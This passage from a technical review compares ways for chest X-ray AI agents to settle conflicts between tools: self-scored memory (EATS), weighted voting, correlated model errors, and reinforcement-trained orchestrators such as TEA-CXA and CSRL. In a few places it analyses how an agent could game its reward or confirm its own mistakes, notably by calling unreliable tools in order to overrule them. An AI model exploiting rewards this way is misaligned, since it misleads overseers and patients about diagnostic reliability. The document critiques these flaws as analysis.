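4. Scoring: after the final answer, the same model scores each tool call on five criteria, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. The call's score is the average.
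5. Storage: the program saves the vector, the calls and their scores as a new entry.

The five criteria are:

- Clinical relevance: the output addresses the condition or task in the question.
- Informational increment: it adds something that the question did not already contain.
- Diagnostic discriminability: it helps to separate competing diagnoses.
- Citation fidelity: the agent's reasoning refers to the output and represents it accurately.
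- Answer consistency: the output supports the agent's final answer.

On ChestAgentBench, accuracy rose with all three orchestrators:

| Orchestrator | MedRAX | MedRAX with EATS memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 85.7% |

Using the memory also cost less, with about 10% fewer tokens per case, because the agent called most of its tools less often.

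With Qwen3-VL 32B, the memory retrieved entries for only 33.1% of cases. If the other cases were unaffected, accuracy on those 33.1% rose by about 3.6 points. Raising the retrieval limit from three entries to ten did not help. Accuracy was then 64.3%, barely above the baseline, probably because the extra entries were less relevant.

The gain with this model may be partly or wholly chance. Li and colleagues also split the questions into five parts and tested each part with a memory built from the other four. Average accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.0%, but the standard deviation between parts was 1.8 points without the memory and 1.6 with it. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.4 points in three parts and fell by 1.6 points in each of the other two. Based on these five differences, the standard error of the average gain is 1.1 points. The larger gain with GPT-5.5 is more convincing, but it has no breakdown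 by part.

### When the agent confirms its own mistakes

The answer-consistency criterion gives a tool a higher score for agreeing with the agent, even when the agent is wrong. The scoring prompt instructs the model not to judge whether the final answer is correct.

Suppose an X-ray shows no pneumonia. One tool wrongly reports pneumonia, another correctly reports none, and the agent accepts the first. Both outputs are relevant, informative and useful for telling diagnoses apart, so each could get 1 on the first three criteria. The wrong tool also gets 1 for citation and 1 for consistency, averaging 1.0. The correct tool gets −0.5 for citation, because the agent dismissed it, and −1 for consistency, averaging 0.3. The third criterion penalises clinically incorrect findings, but the model doing the scoring is the one that just accepted the false finding. If it also gives the correct tool −1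 on that criterion, the tool's average falls to −0.1.

The memory then recommends the wrong tool for similar questions, where the tool may mislead the agent again and get another high score. With Qwen3-VL 32B, the final answer is wrong in more than a third of cases, so this could happen often.

The scores in the memory do not closely follow the tools' accuracy. Without memory, LLaVA-Med's calls received an average score of 0.44 and CheXagent's 0.07, yet CheXagent is more accurate on the same benchmark when each tool answers alone. The comparison is imperfect because the agent gives the tools different prompts and some of CheXagent's outputs were garbled. The grounding model received the highest average, 0.65. Even a box for a finding that isn't there is relevant and easy to cite, so it would score well on several criteria.

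The memory also changed how often the agent cross-checked LLaVA-Med. After a LLaVA-Med call, the probability that the agent called the classifier next fell from 0.29 to 0.16, and the probability that it called LLaVA-Med again rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Li and colleagues interpret this as the agent making better use of reliability information. The shift could equally mean the agent now trusts a weak tool more and seeks fewer second opinions.

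They tested whether self-scoring reduced accuracy by replacing the judge with one that saw the correct answer and scored each call by whether it helped the agent reach that answer. Accuracy was 65.1% with this judge and 65.2% with self-scoring, and they concluded that the two kinds of score are equally useful.

Another explanation is that the scores hardly matter, as with the reliability labels in Yang and colleagues' tests. The entries also record which tools the agent called for similar questions and how it worded its requests, which could help even without scores. In one example, CheXagent returned garbled text to a broad prompt. With the memory, the agent asked specifically about dental prostheses and foreign bodies, and CheXagent gave a usable answer. The comparison doesn't show that self-scores measure reliability accurately, because it did not include a run with shuffled scores, or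 none, to distinguish between the two explanations.

EATS also computes similarity from the text of the question and its options, not from the image. Two patients of the same age with the same symptoms can have almost identical tags even if one X-ray is sharp and the other is blurred, and the blur may make a tool fail. The benchmark may hide this weakness because it averages almost four questions per case, so some of the closest matches may be earlier questions about the same patient.

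MACRO, a related system described in *Evolving Medical Imaging Agents via Experience-driven Self-skill Discovery* (Fan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems but needs known answers. It retrieves past cases by image similarity and stores a case only if the final answer matched the ground truth. The memory alone raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 82.8% to 83.9% on a glaucoma test and from 69.2% to 72.4% on a heart disease test. Because the filter applies to the whole case, if one tool misreads an image and the agent still reaches the right answer, MACRO stores the misleading call as part of a success.

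## Rules for weighing conflicting outputs

The simplest way to settle a conflict between tools is a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that larger groups reach the correct answer more often if all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent. Three independent tools that are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority on 78% of yes-or-no questions, five on 84% and nine on 90%. If each tool is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less accurate. At 40% each, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

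When tools differ in accuracy, an orchestrator can do better by following the best one than by taking a majority vote. If one tool is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time.

*Mind the Tool Failures* tested majority voting with six chest X-ray tools on six sets of images. Six votes can tie, and accuracy depended heavily on how ties were counted. The majority vote had an average accuracy of 77.6% when a tie counted as "no" and 70.9% when it counted as "yes", compared with 74.7% for the best single tool. Most findings are probably absent from most of these images, so "no" is the safer default for accuracy, but it also misses more of the findings that are present.

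### Weighting each vote by reliability

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each vote. If a tool's reliability is p on X-rays both with and without the finding, it outputs yes with probability p when the finding is present and 1 − p when it is absent. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that the finding is present (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent) by p / (1 − p), and a no divides the odds by the same number.

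If the tools' errors are independent, their factors multiply. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds of yes = log(π / (1 − π)) + (weights of the tools that return yes) − (weights of the tools that return no),

where π is the prevalence of the finding and each tool's weight is log(p / (1 − p)). A tool that guesses has weight 0. A tool that is right 99% of the time has weight 4.60.

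In the running example, the finding is present in half of all cases, so the first term is 0. A's yes adds 2.20, and the noes from B and C subtract 1.39 and 0.85. The total is −0.04, so the probability of yes is 0.49. A simple majority vote would have returned no without showing that the two answers are almost equally likely.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that no other rule is right more often, provided the errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The proof is short. For every combination of outputs, a rule has to choose yes or no, and it does best by choosing the more probable answer. The weighted vote does this for every combination. For A, B and C, the combinations are as follows:

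| Outputs | Share of X-rays | Probability that the weighted vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 98.8% |
| A and B against C | 23% | 93.9% |
| A and C against B | 15% | 84.0% |
| B and C against A | 11% | 50.9% |

The weighted vote is right on 90.2% of X-rays overall, barely more than A alone, and it gives the same answer as a simple majority in every row. With these three tools, the weights are useful for the confidence figures in the last column, because a two-to-one vote can mean 94% confidence or 51%.

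*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) notes that with three voters, the only rules worth considering are to follow the majority or to follow the best voter. Following the best voter is better if its odds of being right exceed the product of the other two voters' odds. A's odds are 9, and the product for B and C is 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, so the orchestrator should follow the majority. If A were right 91% of the time instead of 90%, the orchestrator should follow A on every X-ray.

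The prevalence term comes from a later proof by Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*. If 5% of X-rays show the finding, the probability of "yes" in the example falls from 49% to 5%. Below a prevalence of about 1.2%, "no" is still more probable even when all three tools return "yes". The theorem also has a term for unequal stakes, which changes the best decision but not the probability.

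A tool whose sensitivity and specificity differ needs two weights, log(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)) for a "yes" and log(specificity / (1 − sensitivity)) for a "no". If B in the example has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65%, its "no" has a weight of 2.56 and the probability of "yes" is 0.23. If the two figures are swapped, the weight is 1.00 and the probability is 0.59.

Questions with more than two options also need a different formula. If there are K options and a tool's wrong answers are spread evenly over the others, the tool's weight is log(p × (K − 1) / (1 − p)). CheXagent was right on 39.5% of the six-choice questions in ChestAgentBench, so its weight is 1.18. The yes-or-no formula would give −0.43, which would treat CheXagent's answer as evidence against that answer, even though the model does much better than guessing.

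### Weights from a short record

The weights so far depend on knowing each tool's reliability, but in practice the orchestrator has only a track record. A tool with five correct answers out of five has a raw success rate of 100%, so it gets an infinite weight and overrides all the others. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that with a Beta prior the best weight is log(α / β), where α and β are the prior's parameters plus the tool's counts of correct and incorrect answers, respectively. With a uniform prior, five out of five gives log(6 / 1), or 1.79.

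Berend and Kontorovich compared several sets of weights in simulations with five experts whose skills varied at random. Weights based on raw success rates beat a cruder rule, which weighted each expert by their success rate minus one half, only after about 60 scored answers per expert. The Beta weights did better than both throughout.

When a conflict is close, a single answer in a tool's record can change the verdict. Suppose A, B and C each have a record of 20 answers, with 18, 16 and 14 correct. The probability of yes is then 0.47. If A had 19 correct answers, the probability would be 0.58, and the verdict would change to yes.

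A tool's record can also be off by more than this. A tool that is actually right 75% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 of its first 20 answers right. If A is such a tool, its yes should have a weight of 1.10 instead of 2.20, and the probability that the answer is yes is 0.24.

Weights can also fail when the cases change. *Mind the Tool Failures* used logistic regression to learn a weight for each tool from labelled cases. On new images from the two training datasets, this was about two percentage points more accurate than a majority vote that counted ties as no. On a separate pneumonia dataset, its accuracy was 45.9%, against 74.5% for the majority vote. A likely cause is CheXagent, which was the most accurate of the six tools on both training datasets but the least accurate on the pneumonia set. A plain majority vote is a reasonable fallback when the tools are of roughly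 similar quality and have no track record on the cases at hand. A trained policy can also replace fixed weights.

### When B and C share errors

Suppose again that B and C tend to miss the same faint findings, so that both are right on 60% of X-rays and both wrong on 10%. The probability that both return no is then 0.10 if the finding is present and 0.60 if it is absent. Two noes therefore divide the odds of yes by 6, rather than by 9.33 as they would if B and C were independent. The odds are now 9 / 6 = 1.5, and the probability of yes is 0.60.

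The table compares this case with the others:

| Case | Weight of A's yes | Combined weight of the two noes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, correct reliabilities | 2.20 | 2.23 | 0.49 |
| Shared errors, included in the calculation | 2.20 | 1.79 | 0.60 |
| Shared errors, false estimates of reliability | 1.45 | 3.21 | 0.15 |
| Independent errors, A right only 75% of the time | 1.10 | 2.23 | 0.24 |

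The third row uses the estimates of 0.81, 0.89 and 0.76 that come from treating agreement between B and C as a sign of accuracy. The orchestrator would report "no" with 85% confidence when "yes" is the better answer. The shared errors distort the weights and also make the two "no" answers look like separate evidence.

It takes very little overlap to change the verdict. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula that connects overlap and correlation. If two tools have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

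e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

B and C are both wrong on a fraction 0.06 + 0.183ρ of X-rays, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The answer changes from no to yes once this fraction exceeds 0.0625, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.014. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between language models, the probability of yes is 0.65.

Shared errors also change which rule is best. When B and C are both wrong on 10% of X-rays, a majority vote is right 87% of the time, so the orchestrator should follow A instead. B and C are still a useful check, since A is right on 98% of the X-rays where all three agree.

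Negative correlation between tools' errors can help. If B and C never failed on the same X-ray, they would be right whenever they agreed, and a majority of the three would be right 95% of the time. A weak tool that fails on different cases can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that repeats another tool's mistakes.

If the log contains enough scored cases, a developer can count how often B and C are wrong together and treat their joint output as a single piece of evidence. This becomes impractical with many tools, because six yes-or-no tools have 64 possible combinations of outputs. A rougher correction is to divide the combined weight of k agreeing tools by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the factor Kohli uses to count effective votes. For B and C, this gives a probability of 0.59, close to the correct 0.60, but it may be less accurate for other tools.

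### How often models make the same mistakes

Two tools that learned from the same data can learn the same mistakes. For example, the labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public dataset, come from software that sometimes misreads radiologists' reports. Tools that share a base model are also likely to share its weaknesses, since each changes only part of its behaviour. Agreement between such tools is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Three of the six tools in *Mind the Tool Failures* are versions of one network design trained on different datasets, so a simple majority vote gives that design half the votes.

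The extreme case is a tool that copies the other tools' answers. *The Significance of Independent Decisions* shows that a voter who only follows others should get a weight of zero. An orchestrator can avoid causing this by sending each tool the X-ray without the other tools' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Pairs of models from a leaderboard of 71 did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, after adjusting for other differences, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. One pair of Llama models, a text model and a version of it that also reads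 images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed.

But models from different suppliers are not reliably independent. In the same data, when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although the companies have disclosed no connection. Kohli found correlations from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs of models, and the three highest were all for models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

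Gorbett and colleagues also found only a small benefit from mixing model families. They trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activations. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The formula above explains why, since even uncorrelated tools are sometimes wrong together, and a more independent second tool may also be less accurate.

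These overlaps remove most of the gain from voting. Kohli's nine models would have reached about 94% accuracy on the main test if they had voted independently. Their majority vote was actually right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the majority's score only to 72.2%, partly because the nine models were nearly equal in accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates error rates from agreement alone, scored 70.7%, a much milder version of the failure in the third row of the table above. On another of Kohli's datasets, that method beat the simple majority by 0.8 points.

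The same pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4%, so the main difficulty was recognising it.

Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the tools are wrong together on a share β of questions, no rule that picks one of their answers can be right more often than 1 − β. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that this would happen on 2.3% of problems. Pairwise correlations can thus underestimate how often every tool fails, so a developer has to count those cases directly.

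*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed on six of 46 hard science questions, and it notes that some shared failures may come from faulty questions or answer keys. The gain from voting in *Mind the Tool Failures* suggests that specialist X-ray tools share somewhat fewer errors than general language models do. Determining how much a given set of tools overlaps requires comparing their errors on the same scored cases.

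### Conflicts that are not votes

A weighted vote works only when tools answer the same question, and they often answer slightly different ones. One tool may return "pneumonia" and another "lung opacity", a hazy area that pneumonia can cause. A program that compares the words would record a conflict, although both can be true.

An agent can fix this by listing the possible conditions and asking how probable each output is under each of them. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, 20% have an opacity with another cause and 60% have clear lungs. A tool returns "opacity" for 80% of patients in the first two groups and 20% in the third. An "opacity" result then raises the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 36%. It supports the first tool's answer but doesn't help distinguish pneumonia from other causes of opacity.

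Silence should be weighted similarly, because a report generator that does not mention an effusion has not necessarily ruled one out. If it mentions effusions in 70% of X-rays that show one and in 5% of those that don't, the probability of silence is 0.30 with an effusion and 0.95 without. The weight of its silence is then log(0.95 / 0.30), or 1.15 towards no. An explicit no from the same tool might deserve more weight.

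When a tool conflicts with the orchestrator's own knowledge, the orchestrator can count as one more voter, weighted by its own track record. GPT-4o answered 56.4% of the six-choice questions in ChestAgentBench correctly without tools, which gives it a weight of 1.87. It should therefore keep its answer if only CheXagent, with a weight of 1.18, disagrees. If LLaVA-Med, with a weight of 0.70, chose the same option as CheXagent, the two tools' combined weight would be 1.88, almost equal to GPT-4o's. This method assumes that the voters' errors are independent and that each voter is equally reliable on every type of question. CheXagent's much better results on CheXbench show that the second assumption can be badly wrong.

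The orchestrator has to record its own answer before it reads the tools' outputs. Otherwise its vote may simply repeat theirs, as the small models that Zhou and colleagues trained tended to repeat their peers' mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a confident but false explanation can prevail over a short correct answer. They gave six larger models the answers of four peers, with or without the peers' reasoning, on two tests. When the peers were ordinary models and one was much stronger than the rest, seeing the reasoning raised accuracy in nine of 12 comparisons, by 4.1 points on average. When three peers deliberately gave subtly wrong answers with plausible reasoning, seeing the reasoning raised accuracy in three comparisons and lowered it in six, for an average loss of 1.8 points. The tests had only 90 and 40 questions, so the result of each comparison is only a rough estimate.

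So explanations seem to help when better sources also write better arguments. This may not hold for a specialist model that writes fluent text, because it can describe a finding in detail whether or not the finding is there. For the vote, the harness can remove the explanations and combine only the answers, using each tool's past accuracy. The orchestrator can still use an explanation to find something to check, such as the part of the lung where a tool reports an opacity.

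## Training an agent to choose between conflicting tools

A voting rule needs a reliability figure for every tool. A developer can instead train the orchestrator on cases with known answers, so that it learns from its own successes and failures which tool to trust. Training stores the tools' track records as small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes.

### Learning from groups of attempts

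In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The medical agents below all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. When two tools disagree about an X-ray, one round of training goes like this:

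1. Attempts: the orchestrator answers the same question several times, for example eight. Its text generation is partly random, so it may trust the first tool in some attempts and the second in others.
2. Rewards: a program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Comparison: the program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
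4. Update: the program changes the parameters slightly, so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely. It ignores passages that the tools wrote.

If three of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has −0.77.

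One question provides little evidence about a tool, but the updates accumulate over many questions. Suppose the first tool is right in 75% of conflicts about pneumonia and the second in 75% of conflicts about fractures. Three out of four updates then favour the first tool on pneumonia questions and the second on fracture questions. The orchestrator can learn to favour the right tool for each if it can tell the two kinds of question apart. Nobody has to choose the classes of cases in advance, but the classes the model learns are not visible.

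The model also doesn't need to learn the 75% figure. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, it gets the most reward by trusting the first tool in every pneumonia conflict, whether that tool is right 55% or 95% of the time.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this happens in under 1% of conflicts if the orchestrator trusts each tool half the time, but in 66% if it trusts the same tool 95% of the time. A strong initial preference for the wrong tool is therefore slow to disappear. *DAPO* (2025) avoids training on these groups by sampling extra questions and discarding those on which all attempts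 succeed or all fail.

*DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. This kind of training seems mainly to make correct answers more likely when the model could already produce them. That may be enough for choosing between tools, since one of them has often supplied the correct answer.

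### TEA-CXA: learning to choose between two tools

Huai and colleagues used GRPO to train a "tool-expertise-aware" chest X-ray agent, TEA-CXA. Its orchestrator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read images. Its two tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, are medical models that answer questions about images.

Huai and colleagues prompt the orchestrator to pick one tool at random and trust it when the two disagree, so that it does not simply favour the tool with the more detailed explanation. Random choice should also produce the mixture of attempts that GRPO needs, though they report no run without this instruction. A correct final answer earns 1 point, and correctly formatted tool calls and answers earn 0.1 each. The reward does not depend on which tool the orchestrator trusted.

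The evaluation used three-fold cross-validation on 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench. The questions were split into three parts, and each part was used to test an agent trained on the other two.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained without tools | 62.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 66.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.2% |
| MedRAX's method with the same orchestrator and tools, no training | 69.6% |
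| TEA-CXA | 73.8% |

The untrained agent did slightly worse than Lingshu alone, so consulting a second tool did not help until the agent had learned to choose between the tools. When the tools disagreed and at least one was right, TEA-CXA chose the correct answer 63.8% of the time. MedRAX's method, again the best of the untrained ones, did so 57.5% of the time.

These percentages correspond to 174 conflicts, of which TEA-CXA resolved 111 correctly and MedRAX's method 100. An agent that always trusted Lingshu, the tool with the better overall record, would have done almost as well as MedRAX's method. Lingshu answered 22 more of the 618 questions correctly than MedGemma, which implies that it was right in 98 of the conflicts (56%) and MedGemma in 76. Training added 13 correct choices to Lingshu's 98, but the standard error on 174 conflicts is nearly 4 percentage points, so part of the gain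 may be chance.

The results by subset give only weak evidence that the agent learned to judge individual cases. On the SLAKE questions, where Lingshu is much more accurate than the other tool, TEA-CXA chose correctly in 26 of 29 conflicts. On the OpenI questions, where the two tools are equally accurate, it chose correctly in 67 of 119 (56%), which is not clearly better than choosing at random. If it had chosen correctly in all 174 conflicts and its other answers had stayed the same, its overall accuracy would have been about 84%.

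Some of the improvement also didn't come from choosing between tools. TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu, but only 13 of those came from the conflicts above, so at least nine of its correct answers must have been to questions that both tools got wrong. The orchestrator probably learned something about the questions, as it did when Huai and colleagues trained it without tools.

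*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined a similar question for agents that can crop and enlarge images. Training mainly reduced the errors the tool caused on questions the model could already answer. It did less to help the model use the tool on questions it had been getting wrong.

Yang and colleagues had limited success training models to resist planted search errors. TEA-CXA also had an easier task than those models, because it could often find the correct answer in the other tool's output. Li and colleagues' scored memory raised accuracy on the same 618 questions from 66.2% to 69.7% without any training, but with a different orchestrator and different tools.

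### CSRL: six tools and an ideal chooser

*Mind the Tool Failures* starts from the gap between the best single tool and an ideal chooser that picks the right tool for each case. For classifiers A, B and C with independent errors, the best tool is right on 90% of X-rays, and at least one of the three is right on 99.4%. An orchestrator can't close most of this 9.4-percentage-point gap, because the ideal chooser already knows the correct answer. If the orchestrator sees only the three outputs, it can't do better than the weighted vote, which is right on 90.2%.

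An ideal chooser that is given the correct answer also becomes more accurate as tools are added, even if the tools only guess. If six tools guess yes or no at random, at least one is right 98% of the time. The paper's formal definition avoids this problem by giving the ideal chooser only the image, the question and the tools' outputs, but its chart of accuracy rising with each added tool uses the chooser that is given the answer. To close more of the gap than a vote can, an agent needs more information, such as signs in the image that a certain tool is likely to fail.

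The paper's method, Collaborative Synergy Reinforcement Learning (CSRL), trains the same Qwen model as TEA-CXA to judge whether a given disease is present. The agent can call six chest X-ray tools and answers with a probability between 0 and 1. Its reward has three parts:

- Brier reward: 1 − (p − y)², where p is the agent's probability and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. The agent earns this only if it has received at least one valid tool result.
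- Override reward: 0.1 if the agent is right and the majority of the tools it called are wrong, and −0.1 if the agent is wrong and the majority are right.
- Format reward: 0.1 for an answer in the required form.

Suppose the disease is present but four of the six tools return no. An agent that answers 0.6 earns 0.84 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.04. One that answers 0.4 is wrong along with the majority, so it earns 0.64 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.74.

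The Brier reward encourages the agent to learn how reliable the tools are, not just which is better. If the disease is present in 70% of the cases that look alike to the agent, the agent earns the highest average reward by answering 0.7.

The override reward is meant to encourage the agent to correct a mistaken majority. The paper proves that its average value is 0.1 times the difference between the majority's error rate and the agent's, and concludes that maximising it also maximises the agent's lead over the best single tool. But the proof assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect the majority's error rate. The majority includes only the tools that the agent called, so the agent could in principle get more reward by calling tools that are likely to be wrong and then overruling them. This incentive is weak because the override reward is small compared with the Brier reward.

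CSRL also trains more often on cases where the tools disagree. It counts how many of the six tools are right in each training case and calculates the entropy of the split, which is highest when three tools are right and three are wrong, and zero when all six are right or all six are wrong. Cases with higher entropy get a larger share of each training batch. A five-to-one split has the same entropy whether the five tools are right or wrong, so the extra sampling should not teach the agent that large majorities are less reliable than they are.

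### Results on six datasets

CSRL trained on images from two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The table shows its accuracy and that of some competing methods on new images from both datasets and on four other datasets.

| Dataset | CSRL | Majority vote (a tie counts as no) | CheXzero | Best tool per disease | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 85.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
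| MIMIC-CXR | 81.0% | 77.4% | 74.6% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 66.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.5% | 93.4% | 90.4% | 82.2% | 50.2% |
| NIH-Google | 88.9% | 83.0% | 78.1% | 86.6% | 74.6% |
| RSNA | 77.2% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Average | 82.2% | 77.6% | 74.7% | 73.4% | 64.0% |

CSRL beat CheXzero, the best single specialist on average, by 7.5 percentage points. It beat the majority vote by 4.6 points, although its lead over the vote on VinDr-CXR was negligible.

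Accuracy can make a model that usually answers "no" look better than it is. On ChestX-ray14, the untrained Qwen model without tools had an accuracy of 72.2%, higher than CSRL. But its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are correct, was only 15.5%, compared with 30.1% for CSRL. Across all six datasets, CSRL averaged an F1 of 57.8%, compared with 52.8% for the majority vote and 51.0% for CheXzero, so its advantage does not come from answering "no" more often.

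The paper also tested CSRL with parts of the method removed or reduced. These figures are averages over CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, up to six tools | 77.8% | 55.8% |
| No extra sampling of disagreements | 75.6% | 51.3% |
| No override reward | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| 10% of the training data | 74.9% | 51.9% |
| Smaller orchestrator (3 billion parameters) | 74.5% | 54.4% |
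| Up to three tools | 77.6% | 54.3% |
| Up to two tools | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| One tool | 70.3% | 52.4% |

The extra sampling had a larger effect than the override reward. The paper gives no error ranges, so the one-point drop in accuracy without the override reward could be due to chance.

In *MMedAgent-RL*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found cases of disagreement useful. They trained an agent to make the final decision after reading the opinions of three models acting as medical specialists. Training began with cases that all three specialists got right, moved on to cases that only some got right, and ended with cases that all three got wrong. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 59.3% without this training to 65.1% after the first stage, 71.5% after the second and 73.2% after the third. The second stage brought the largest gain, though the fixed order makes it hard to compare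 the stages fairly.

CSRL rarely trains on cases that every tool gets wrong, because they may have faulty labels or be too hard for the tools, but Xia and colleagues use them to teach the agent to reject a mistaken consensus. The tools' track records can't help in such cases unless the orchestrator has knowledge of its own, so CSRL's choice seems safer for a small model whose tools read X-rays better than it does.

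### Why the third tool matters

With CSRL, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the agent could call three tools instead of two, and hardly changed with more than three. One likely reason is that a third tool can break the tie when two disagree.

The agent with one tool seems to have learned to copy CheXagent, since its accuracy was identical to CheXagent's, at 78.6% on CheXpert and 50.7% on ChestX-ray14. This suggests that the orchestrator contributes little from its own reading of the X-ray. That matters because the paper did not test the same orchestrator trained without tools, so the main results alone can't show how much of the gain comes from combining tools.

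*xRouter* (2025) describes a similar outcome for an agent trained to send questions to other language models. The developers hoped the agent would switch models in response to intermediate results or combine several answers, but it repeatedly settled into analysing the question, picking one model and formatting the reply. When one choice is usually good enough, an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have little incentive to try anything more elaborate.

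### When the best tool on record is the worst choice

The "best tool per disease" method in the results table relies on an ordinary track record: for each disease, it always uses the tool that performed best on past data. This is close to what many developers would build first. It beat the majority vote by about three percentage points on new images from the training hospitals, but over all six datasets it averaged 73.4%, compared with 77.6% for the majority vote.

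Almost all of that gap comes from RSNA, an X-ray dataset that tests only for pneumonia. Without RSNA, the two methods tie at 78.2%. On RSNA, the best-tool method scored 49.2%, the same as CheXagent, so it had evidently chosen CheXagent for pneumonia. The choice was reasonable because CheXagent led on both training datasets, but any of the other five tools would have scored at least 68.3%.

CheXagent's sensitivity to pneumonia was still high on RSNA, but its specificity had collapsed. Its accuracy and F1, taken together with other models' scores on the same images, imply that it found most of the pneumonias but also returned yes for more than 60% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A hospital could discover this quickly by testing the model on a few dozen X-rays from its own healthy patients.

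More cases from the training hospitals would not have prevented the mistake, because they would only have made the estimates for those hospitals more precise. Dividing the cases by disease did not help either, because the relevant difference was where the images came from.

CSRL was trained on the same two datasets and still scored 77.2% on RSNA, whereas logistic regression, with its fixed weights, scored only 45.9%. The paper does not establish why CSRL did so much better. CSRL's input included the disagreements between CheXagent and other tools, and training with the Brier reward may have led it to give a lower probability in such cases. Its robustness probably depends on consulting several tools, since the one-tool version did as badly as CheXagent on ChestX-ray14.

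### The costs of a learned record

Nobody can read what a trained agent has learned about its tools' reliability entry by entry, as they could read a log. If a hospital finds that a hundred of its past scores were wrong, it can delete them from a log and recalculate the tool's reliability in seconds. With a trained agent, the dependable remedy is to correct the labels and retrain it. A developer can still test what the agent has learned, for instance by swapping the names attached to two tools' answers. If the agent then switches to the other answer, it is relying more on the tool's name than on the content.

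Training also requires many labelled cases. TEA-CXA trained on about 412 questions in each fold, and CSRL used roughly 19,000 cases. Poor labels may do harm even in large numbers. Adding images from ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from software, to CSRL's training data lowered its accuracy on new ChestX-ray14 images from 66.4% to 63.8%.

Training takes more computation as the number of tools grows, because every attempt involves new tool calls. CSRL made 16 attempts per case, or about 300,000 in total. Huai and colleagues limited TEA-CXA to two tools to keep the computation manageable.

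An agent rewarded for good answers may still use its tools poorly. *RadAgent* describes training a chest CT agent with ten tools and a diagnostic checklist. Without a reward term for the order and coherence of tool calls, the agent stopped following the checklist. It explored less and wrote worse reports when the term was included from the start. The final version introduced the term partway through training.

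Changes to the toolset are a further problem. *RadAgent* acknowledges that its agent is optimised for the tools available during training and may perform less well as they change. It proposes repeating the training after a substantial change, and presents this as an advantage over workflows that people design by hand. That is fair, but an explicit track record takes less work to update, because a developer has to rescore only the tools that changed.

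Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a router that decides after each answer whether to stop or call another language model. In *RLCascadeRouter*, they report that the router can use models that were not part of its training without being retrained.

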